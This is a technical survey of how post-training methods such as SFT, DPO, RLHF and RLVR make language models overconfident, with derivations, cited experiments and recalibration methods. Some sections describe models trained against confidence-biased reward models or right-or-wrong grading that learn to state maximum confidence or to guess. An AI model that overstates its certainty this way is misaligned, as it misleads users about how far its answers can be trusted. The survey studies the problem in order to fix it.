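Jin and colleagues call this miscalibration because, they argue, a well-calibrated model should give right responses higher probabilities. That property is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Their comparison shows that a high probability was a poorer sign of a right response after training. But it doesn't match probabilities with accuracy, and a rise in confidence is not overconfidence if accuracy rises by the same amount.

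Three other runs added a term to the GRPO objective that rewarded or penalised entropy. Penalising entropy made confidence rise more and separation fall more than under plain GRPO. Rewarding it reduced both changes, and the larger of the two rewards reduced them more. The more entropy a run lost, the more its confidence rose, although four runs of one model are a small sample.

Training on mathematics also lowered the model's entropy on prompts from other fields, though by less than on mathematical prompts. Entropy on answers is a separate measure, but if it fell similarly in other fields, that may help explain why near-certain errors on trivia rose in the last stage of Tülu 3, which used rewards from automatic checks.

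### Why the studies blame different stages

DPO harmed calibration most consistently. It made calibration worse in the sampling test on Zephyr and multiplied near-certain errors in both lineages that Huang and colleagues followed. The effects of SFT varied most, from an improvement after one epoch on OpenAssistant to a fourfold rise in near-certain errors in Tülu 3. RLHF with a learned reward model is hard to judge because only one of these experiments isolated it, and that experiment used LoRA.

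The size of the SFT set alone cannot explain the variation. Zhu and colleagues expected larger and more varied data to do less harm, and Zephyr's 200,000 dialogues fit that. But Tülu 3's near-certain errors rose even with a mixture of 940,000 examples. Differences in measurement may explain part of this. Nakkiran and colleagues used answer frequency, which penalizes a model only if it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of a single answer, which for a base model also depend on its confidence in the wording and format. During SFT, a model learns that a short name is the expected reply and stops spreading probability over other ways of continuing the text, which raises the probability of both right and wrong names.

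A test on the public Tülu 3 models could separate these explanations. If answer frequency stayed calibrated after SFT while the per-token average became overconfident, the change would be mostly in format. If both became overconfident, SFT would have removed some of the model's information about how likely its answers are to be correct.

The effect of a training stage also depends on the model it starts from. Huang and colleagues applied DPO, with 3,000 preference pairs, to a Mistral 7B model that had already been post-trained. The model made 1,630 near-certain errors after one pass, almost the same as the 1,615 they report for the start of the run, but 2,409 after eight passes. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The loss of accuracy could account for about 0.05 of the 0.13 rise in ECE, and higher confidence for the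 rest.

Brief preference training on an already overconfident model can thus look harmless, as RLHF did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Preference training can seriously damage calibration when it runs longer or starts from a well-calibrated model, as in Zephyr. The number of passes and the model's initial state both seem to affect the result, but readers can infer little about either from labels such as "SFT" and "DPO".

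The effect of RLVR also depends on such settings. Jin and colleagues found that models lost more entropy when trained on smaller sets of problems, and usually lost more on sets of similar problems than on random sets of the same size. Zhu and colleagues suspected something similar about Alpaca. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy term during training to keep the model's entropy near its starting level. Its accuracy on a competition maths test kept rising and ended higher than with plain GRPO, so in this case the model did not need to lose entropy to become more accurate.

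## Why does training on rewards and preferences make models overconfident?

RLHF and RLVR both adjust a model's weights to raise its expected reward. This is the sum, over all possible responses y, of the reward r(y) times the probability π(y) that the model gives that response:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Expected reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its fixed reward, so it is linear in the probabilities. If answer A has a higher reward than answer B, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises expected reward by the same amount whether A already has 10% or 98%. Expected reward is therefore highest when the answer with the highest reward has all the probability.

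Under log-loss, by contrast, the benefit of adding a little probability to an answer y shrinks as the model's probability for it, π(y), grows. If y is correct a fraction p(y) of the time, this benefit is proportional to p(y)/π(y). Moving probability between answers stops helping when this ratio is the same for all of them, which happens when π(y) equals p(y) for every answer.

Suppose a model assigns correct probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to four possible answers on a large group of questions that it cannot tell apart. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each answer's average reward equals its chance of being right. If the model samples from its own probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the top answer, it is right 70% of the time, so training on this reward removes the other three answers.

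Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this outcome "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response, because the policy that maximizes reward gives only the top-scoring response. They argue that collapse matters even when someone wants only the best translation or summary, because it destroys the full distribution that lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

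### What the KL penalty does and doesn't prevent

To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training, π₀. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is now

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term is a constant, and the second is largest, at zero, only when π equals π\*.

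Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In the example, the model already gave the top answer 70% because it was right 70% of the time. The reward averages to the same 70% over questions the model can't tell apart. The update counts that 70% again as if it were new evidence, which makes the model overconfident.

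| Policy | Probability of top answer | Accuracy of top answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer | Log-loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 52% | 0.94 |
| β = 1 | 81% | 70% | 59% | 0.98 |
| β = 0.2 | 98% | 70% | 69% | 1.50 |
| No penalty | 100% | 70% | 70% | infinite |

At β = 0.2, the model is 98% confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time. Developers see the fourth column rise during training, and this helps users who sample a single answer. But those users could get the same 70% accuracy from the original model by taking its most probable answer.

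The penalty does little to prevent overconfidence because it averages over the trained model's own responses. Dropping the three less likely answers altogether adds a penalty of only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, times β. The same change would make log-loss infinite, because log-loss averages over the true answers, and 30% of them would have a probability of zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty stops any answer that started with a nonzero probability from reaching exactly zero, but at β = 0.2 each of the three answers has a probability of only 0.7%.

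The same sharpening can improve calibration when a model starts out underconfident, because moving probability towards the most common answer then makes its confidence more accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through grade-school maths. Sharpening does the most harm on questions where the model's best guess is often wrong.

### Real training stops before the optimum

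The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. A developer's choice of stopping point can therefore matter as much as β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from expected reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune β carefully.

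How fast a model loses entropy also depends on training settings unrelated to the reward. Jin and colleagues varied one such setting in their RLVR runs, which used the training method GRPO. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it, and by default it stops pushing the probability further once the ratio of new to old leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. When they raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose during training instead of falling. When they lowered the lower limit to 0.72, entropy fell further than in any other run in this comparison. Making more weight updates per batch of responses made entropy change faster in both directions.

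They argue that a higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens in successful responses gain more probability before clipping stops the increase. They trace most of the entropy loss under the default limits to the tokens that training reinforces, which makes sense because a sampled token is usually one the model already favoured. They measured token entropy over whole solutions, so the results don't show how confidence in the final answer would have changed. The results do show that entropy can rise or fall with the same reward and data, so linearity alone cannot predict how overconfident a given model will become.

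### DPO and the growing margin

DPO has no explicit reward, but it uses the formula for π\* in reverse. Solving that formula for the reward gives β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, and DPO treats this quantity as the model's implicit reward for y. The training loss on a pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

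is the margin by which training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one.

Huang and colleagues prove that the loss sets no limit on this margin. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. They argue that when a pair concerns a fact missing from the original model, training can widen the margin only by inflating the logits, which pushes the model towards certainty.

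The proof assumes that the pair always has the same label. Suppose instead that A beats B a share p of the time. The expected loss is then

$$-p\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

and its slope is β(σ(βΔ) − p). It reaches zero when σ(βΔ) = p, which is a finite margin for any p other than 0 or 1. This is log-loss applied to the question of which response wins, so DPO is calibrated to preferences in the same sense that pretraining is calibrated to text. If 60% of annotators prefer the answer that repeats a popular misconception, the implicit reward will correctly predict that 60%, and training will raise the probability of the misconception.

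A finite margin can still mean near-certainty. At the optimum, the odds between the two responses are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the original model gave A and B equal probability and 60% of annotators prefer A, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the default in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the odds become about 58 to 1, leaving B with under 2% of A and B's combined probability. The formula predicts more overconfidence at a smaller β, and Huang and colleagues found this when they compared values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The ECE, the number of near-certain errors and the gap between the two highest first-token logits all increased as β fell.

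The odds apply to whole responses, so if A and B are long replies that differ in tone, length and structure, a factor of 58 may be spread over a hundred tokens and change no single fact by much. But if they are short replies that differ only in a name, the odds between the two names change by the full factor.

Most preference sets contain each pair only once, with one label, so the theorem's assumption holds for any single pair. On a first pass over the data, a model can't easily treat every pair as unique, and similar pairs with opposite labels push it in opposite directions. After many passes it can memorise the individual labels, and nothing then limits the margin on those pairs. In Huang and colleagues' ten-pass run on 3,000 pairs, the average gap between the top two first-token logits on factual questions grew from 3.61 to 4.51, raising the odds between the two tokens from about 37 to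 1 to about 91 to 1. This growth was steady but far from runaway, partly because the push to widen the margin weakens as the margin grows. The strength of that push, σ(−βΔ), is 0.5 at the start and less than 0.01 once βΔ reaches 5.

One of their results fits the theorem badly. Qwen3-8B started with high first-token entropy, close to the condition under which they predict runaway growth, yet its logit gap stayed near 2.2 during DPO. They present this model as a control but don't explain why high entropy would have prevented that growth.

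### When a minority preference disappears

Xiao and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, which they called preference collapse. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, a model trained on human preferences comes to ignore alternative answers that may be correct, so it concentrates probability on fewer answers and becomes more confident.

The example with 58-to-1 odds is a case of this. Four in ten annotators preferred B, but the trained model almost never gives it. RLHF with a learned reward model has the same optimum if the reward model predicts the annotators' choices correctly and the developer uses the same β. Such disagreement is common. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

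Preference collapse is therefore better understood as a consequence of the KL formula than as a separate cause. If the model initially favors neither response, the trained model would match the annotators' split only at β = 1. At lower β, it exaggerates the majority's preference.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Training a model to maximize expected reward would sharpen its probabilities even if the rewards were accurate. Inaccurate rewards can also distort how confident the model claims to be.

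Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. They chose the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently scored the same response higher with a high number than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had a low number and the worse one had a high number, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than before.

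The design isolates the number, so it is good evidence of a bias. But a number after an answer differs from assertive prose, and Leng and colleagues did not test phrases such as "I'm fairly sure". Huang and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to a human preference for assertive answers, but they cite earlier work for this rather than testing it.

Leng and colleagues then trained models against such a reward model using PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. They write that plain PPO worsened the calibration of stated confidence compared with SFT, but their results don't support this for Llama 3 8B, where PPO had lower ECE than SFT in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, most differences in ECE were below 0.02.

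In plain PPO, none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had almost no opportunity to affect training. A more informative variant of the experiment used the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives the sum of accuracy and ECE for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning. A model that always states 100% confidence has a sum of exactly 1.

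| Question set | SFT | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

When training included confidence prompts, Llama stated maximum confidence almost every time, and the AUROC of its confidence on these sets was between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance. The effect was much weaker in Mistral, whose sums rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 from SFT. So the reward model's bias carried over into the stated confidence of at least one model trained with these prompts.

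This mechanism mainly affects stated confidence. A reward model's preference for high confidence numbers or a firm tone doesn't favour "Paris" over "Rome", so this preference alone can't explain the sharpened option probabilities in the MMLU tests.

### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because an abstention always scores 0 and a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0.

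"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench (software engineering tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a mediocre answer that contains made-up facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for these evaluation benchmarks encourage guessing. The argument applies more directly to RLVR if its checker gives no credit for abstaining, because the grade is then also the training reward. Suppose a model answers a hard question with "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks equally among five names, each with a 20% chance of being right. With the KL penalty at β = 0.2, the optimal share of "I don't know" falls to 27%, and at β =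 0.05 it falls below 2%.

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model guesses, but it doesn't require the model to be certain of its guess. The five names in this example have equal rewards, so training leaves them equally likely, and a developer who sampled the model repeatedly would still see that it was unsure. Training makes the model certain when one guess is slightly better than the others, because always giving that guess then earns the highest expected reward.

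### How supervised fine-tuning can do it with log-loss

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so none of this applies to it. Its harm to calibration must come from the content of the examples or from how often the model sees them.

An SFT example usually pairs a question with one plainly stated answer from a person or model that presumably knew it. Suppose the model being trained knows the answers to only 40% of such questions. On the first pass over the data, it still minimises expected log-loss on the other 60% by spreading probability over the plausible answers. But if the examples never include "I don't know", the model learns to guess instead of saying it. A user then sees a plain statement where the base model might have hedged, even if the model's probabilities are still calibrated.

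Repeated passes can then also damage the probabilities, as they did in the image classifiers. A model that memorises such answers becomes almost certain of facts it couldn't have worked out, and it may be just as certain about new questions. This might partly explain why Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did in Zhu and colleagues' SFT runs, since a more capable OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca responses and probably included facts that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did not know.

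There is little direct evidence on how training on unknown facts affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of made-up answers and later raised it. That order would make sense if the model learned the format first and memorised the facts afterwards, but the rate of made-up answers does not measure calibration.

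Huang and colleagues offer a different reason why SFT widens the logit gap less than DPO. Under SFT, the push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. They describe DPO as multiplying this push by an "external accelerator", but in their equation the multiplier is βσ(−βΔ), which is always less than β. At β = 0.1, it shrinks each push to less than a tenth of its size. A better explanation is that varied SFT responses push the model's probabilities in different directions, whereas a preference pair with a fixed label always pushes them the same way.

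### Which causes have the best evidence

The linearity of expected reward has the strongest support as a cause of sharpened probabilities. The mathematics is exact, and results change as it predicts when researchers vary the settings. In Jin and colleagues' runs, confidence rose more when they penalised entropy and less when they rewarded it. DPO harmed calibration more at smaller values of β. But nobody in this literature has tested this directly by training one base model at several values of β, with everything else fixed, and comparing the ECE of its answers with the formula.

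The bias of reward models towards high stated confidence has the cleanest experimental evidence, because the responses differed only in the stated number. It ranks below linearity only because it applies to the confidence a model states and not to the probabilities it assigns, and because its effect after training was large in one model and small in the other.

Repeated passes over one-sided examples may also make models overconfident. Calibration got worse with more passes in both SFT and DPO, but this was seen in only a few 7-billion-parameter models, and no one has separated the effect of memorisation from other changes during training. A developer could do so by comparing several passes over one set of examples with a single pass over a larger set of the same kind, using the same number of training steps.

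Right-or-wrong grading, by contrast, has been studied with a rigorous proof but little measurement. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but they don't measure how much less overconfident a model becomes when it is trained with credit for abstaining. The claim that SFT teaches overconfidence through facts the model doesn't know has the weakest evidence, a plausible mechanism and one indirect result.

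## Is the model's uncertainty destroyed or only hidden?

A post-trained model that puts 99% on nearly every answer may still put slightly less on the answers it gets wrong. If so, its confidence is only on the wrong scale, and a developer can correct it using some labelled questions. But if right and wrong answers get the same probabilities, no rescaling will produce a useful confidence, although other signals in the network may still differ between them. The two cases differ in discrimination, which AUROC measures and ECE does not.

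### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, T, chosen to minimise log-loss on questions with known answers. With two options, dividing by T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so T = 2 takes their square root. The method worked well on Guo and colleagues' image classifiers.

Suppose a model answers 200 yes/no questions. On half of them it gives its answer odds of 81 to 1 (98.8%) and gets 90 of 100 right. On the other half it gives odds of 9 to 1 (90%) and gets 75 right. Its ECE is 0.119. At temperature T = 2, the odds become 9 to 1 (90%) and 3 to 1 (75%), which match its accuracy exactly, so its ECE falls to 0. Its AUROC stays at 0.63.

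Now suppose a second model gives the same odds and also gets 165 questions right, but is right 82.5% of the time in both halves. Its ECE is also 0.119. Log-loss is lowest at T ≈ 2.26, which lowers the confidences to about 87% and 73% and the ECE to about 0.07. But the model's more confident answers are still no more likely to be right, so its AUROC is 0.5. A fall in ECE after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty has survived.

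### One temperature for an early RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues got the first hopeful result in a quick experiment on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of T = 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

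The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why a single temperature can undo most of the change from training. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, training raised the top answer from 70% to 98%. With the rest of the probability split evenly over three other answers, it would also raise 40% to 64% and 90% to 99.9%. Dividing the logits by 2.4 brings the three back to 72%, 40% and 89%. (That 2.4 is close to 2.5 is a coincidence of the value chosen for β.) A smaller β requires a larger temperature, but a single value still nearly reverses the change.

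That calculation assumes a calibrated starting point and a reward that depends only on correctness. If annotators prefer a popular misconception, training moves probability towards it even if the original model gave it little, and adjusting the temperature can't undo this. So the formula implies that training on a reward unrelated to correctness can destroy the information, but not that heavier training must.

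### Wrong answers still get lower probabilities

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, 2024) measured discrimination in 14 post-trained models on five multiple-choice datasets, using two prompt wordings. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated.

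Discrimination improved with accuracy. Falcon 7B, which got 29% of questions right, had an average AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Llama 3 70B reached 0.82 at 78% accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.86 at 87%. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. But Mixtral 8x7B had a lower AUROC than Llama 3 8B (0.62 against 0.71), even though it was right more often (69% against 59%).

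Fine-tuned models retain usable information about their uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues used only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which each model declined to answer, and scores improved substantially under a rule that penalised wrong answers. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Their experiments show that some survives, but they tested no base models, so they cannot show how much was lost.

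Huang and colleagues' counts on factual questions support the same conclusion as Plaut and colleagues' results, although Huang and colleagues argue that post-training ruins confidence as a warning signal. Across their five post-trained models, near-certain answers were right 74% to 89% of the time and all other answers 22% to 34% of the time. Classifying answers only as near-certain or not gives an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.77, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, even allowing for the inconsistencies in their tables.

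### A separate temperature for every token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that few tokens in most responses carry an answer or a fact, so a single temperature fitted to whole responses can leave the model overconfident on those tokens. The paper's method adds one small network layer that reads the model's last hidden state (the internal vector from which it computes the logits) and predicts a temperature for each token. All the logits at one position share a temperature, so the most likely token stays the most likely.

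They trained the layer on general instruction data unrelated to the tests. When the model's top token matched the example response, they used ordinary log-loss. When it didn't, they trained the layer toward a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which lowers confidence. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column is the Brier score from using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence on every question.

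| Question set | ECE, no scaling | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive | Brier, adaptive | Brier, constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

The drop in ECE is large, but the Brier scores are less encouraging. On MMLU and TriviaQA the corrected confidence does only slightly better than the constant forecast, and on TruthfulQA it does worse. It also does worse on TruthfulQA for the other two models Xie and colleagues tested. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, which requires knowing the accuracy in advance.

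It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reading the hidden state. On MMLU, the same layer had an ECE of 0.226 when trained with ordinary log-loss, so most of the improvement over the single temperature came from the loss that lowers confidence on mistakes.

The single temperature did little here, whereas Kadavath and colleagues' temperature worked on three tests. One difference is that Xie and colleagues fitted theirs to chat responses and applied it to exam and trivia questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, so they retrain the model instead of rescaling its outputs.

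### The same answer, shown as the user's

Another way to look for hidden uncertainty is to change who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six post-trained models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options presented as the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct, and repeated this for all four options.

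On average, models were 16 percentage points more confident in the assistant's answers when confidence was measured with P(True), 18 with a written percentage and 27 with a phrase. The gap also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (8, 11 and 22 points), on math problems and on questions without listed options. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user. The researchers suggest that a model treats its own answer as one it must have had a reason to give.

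The table compares average ECE across the six models with that of their base versions.

| Way of asking | Base model | Post-trained, own answer | Post-trained, user's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Written percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer into the user's message closed about half of the calibration gap between the post-trained and base models when confidence was measured with P(True), and about five-sixths when it was measured with percentages. With phrases, the post-trained models ended up better calibrated than the base models. The results varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) calibration recovered completely, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.027 for the base version. For Gemma 3 4B, the P(True) ECE fell only from 0.655 to 0.403, compared with 0.021 for the base version.

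Lower confidence can still be uninformative, however. Exactly one option in four is correct, so a forecaster who always says 25% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. When the answer was shown as the user's, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases beat that forecaster, and only slightly. The base models are not always better. The base Gemma 3 4B has an excellent ECE but a Brier score of 0.188, so it barely distinguished right options from wrong ones, and post-training could not have destroyed much of that ability.

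The design has two further weaknesses. The researchers assigned the model its "own" answers instead of letting it choose them, and three-quarters of those answers were wrong. In the prompts for percentages and phrases, the wording also changed slightly along with the position, from "your answer" to "the answer". Still, the trick is easy to use and needs no access to the weights.

### Asking for confidence in words

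If post-training sharpens a model's probabilities, its stated confidence might be a better guide to its uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite *Just Ask for Calibration*, a 2023 study by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, as showing that post-trained models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their probabilities. They also cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues that found that models tend to overstate their confidence, possibly because they imitate how people express certainty.

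In their own results for the chat format, the six post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.22 from option probabilities, 0.61 from written percentages and 0.50 from phrases. These figures seem to directly contradict Tian and colleagues, but the 0.22 almost certainly covers only the option each model preferred, while the other two cover all four options. A model that agrees with whatever answer it is shown does very badly when all four are included, even if its confidence in its own choice is reasonable.

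The prompt can also determine which measure of confidence does better, as it sometimes did in Kim and Kang's experiments, so their results are compatible with both findings. Stated confidence can have a low ECE and still do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, as it did in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. Training a model to state its confidence is a separate matter because it can add a skill that the unmodified model lacks.

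### Errors that survive repeated sampling

Huang and colleagues make the strongest case that the information is lost. They took 1,000 near-certain errors from post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and sampled ten more answers to each question. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's recurred as the same false name. At a temperature of 1, the shares were 44% and 50%. Raising the temperature rarely produced the correct answer, which Mistral gave about 7% of the time at 0.7 and 12% at 1.

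They also report that semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, had an AUROC of 0.78 as a detector in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. The second figure is close to chance, but they don't say which answers the figures cover. In a separate comparison restricted to near-certain answers, agreement among ten samples had almost the same AUROC, 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. If the 0.51 comes from a similar selection, it is weak evidence about the model's answers in general, because choosing only near-certain answers removes most of the variation in confidence that a detector could use.

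Sampling also distinguishes poorly between probabilities near 100%. Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives its first choice 97% on one question and 99.9% on another. Sampling at T = 0.7 raises the 97% to 99.3%, so ten samples all agree about 93% of the time. On the other question they almost always agree, so the samples usually look the same for both questions.

Other signals did better on the near-certain answers. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen, and the entropy of the final layer's predictions had 0.69 and 0.73. Simple classifiers trained on Mistral's hidden states reached about 0.80. So the network can contain a usable signal even when ten samples agree.

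Using that signal is harder. Discarding the fifth of near-certain answers with the highest final-layer entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. These gains are too small to make the remaining answers trustworthy.

### Five fixes at test time

Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that leave the weights alone, here on the post-trained Llama 3 8B:

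- a prompt that tells the model to admit uncertainty
- a second turn in which the model reviews its answer
- a vote over ten samples
- DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer
- refusing to answer when entropy is high

They required a remedy to keep at least 97% of the model's correct answers. The last three met this requirement and removed between 4.8% and 8.3% of the near-certain errors. The prompt kept only 65% of the correct answers and the review kept 81%, and neither removed more errors than DoLa did.

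The 8.3% ceiling is largely due to the 97% rule. With a looser entropy threshold, refusal removed 42% of the near-certain errors in Mistral 7B and kept 83.5% of the correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B it removed 60% and kept 67%. Refusing at random would remove errors and correct answers in equal proportion, so entropy does distinguish between them to some extent. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. Near the strict end of the threshold range, even the small gains are doubtful, since a control run with no remedy removed 3.7% of Mistral's near-certain errors.

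### Why the answer depends on the task and the training

The task matters because a model can lack either the right answer or a sign that its own answer is doubtful. When Mistral was nearly certain of a wrong answer on trivia, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 6 in its predictions. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the median rank was 42. Across all these errors, the true token's logit was on average 9.8 below the top one, or odds of about 18,000 to 1. Even at T = 2.5 the odds would still be 50 to 1, so rescaling could lower the confidence in the false name but would almost never replace it with the true one. Much of the encouraging evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which are easier because they show the model the true answer.

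The effect of the amount of training is harder to judge, because the models behind the hopeful results differ from the others in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model dates from 2022, and all of Plaut and colleagues' models predate the wide use of RLVR. The RLVR runs by Jin, Gao and colleagues are the most direct warning, because a high probability was a poorer sign of a correct response after training than before.

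Preference training shows a different pattern. Calibration kept getting worse during Huang and colleagues' ten-pass DPO run, yet classifiers reading the final model's late layers could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers among those the model was nearly certain about, with an AUROC of 0.804. The comparison model scored 0.809. It is labeled "Mistral-7B Base", but the paper also uses that label elsewhere for the already post-trained model from which the run began. The later DPO passes therefore seem to have damaged the output probabilities far more than the hidden states, but the figures cannot show what the original post-training had already removed.

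## Does a model have to give up calibration to stop making things up?

Developers post-train models partly to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model calibrated to its training text must produce some hallucinations, even if the text contains no errors. Removing them therefore makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Whether this justifies the miscalibration of post-trained models depends on which kind of calibration the theorem covers.

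### Facts that appear only once

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. A model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without ever having seen that comparison, but no rule would let it work out a stranger's birthday or what they ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. The next mention someone writes will therefore be of a birthday missing from the training text about 20% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate. Kalai and Vempala call the share of mentions that are the only one for their fact the monofact rate, and a later paper by Kalai and colleagues calls it the singleton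 rate.

A model that matches its training text should also make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess among the 365 possible dates, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

### The bound

In words, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate, minus the model's miscalibration, minus two corrections that are usually small. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − ε,

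$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

Here g is the model's distribution over statements, with different wordings of one statement counted together, and H is the set of false statements. MF with a hat is the singleton rate, p is the distribution of statements in the source of the training text, and n is the number of training documents. The bound assumes at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one, so a larger s requires true statements to be rarer.

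The miscalibration term, Mis, compares the model's average probability with the text's for each group of statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. Matching these averages is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound is close to the best possible. Their algorithm generates a random unseen statement at a rate equal to the singleton rate and otherwise repeats a random training fact. It is almost perfectly calibrated in their sense, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

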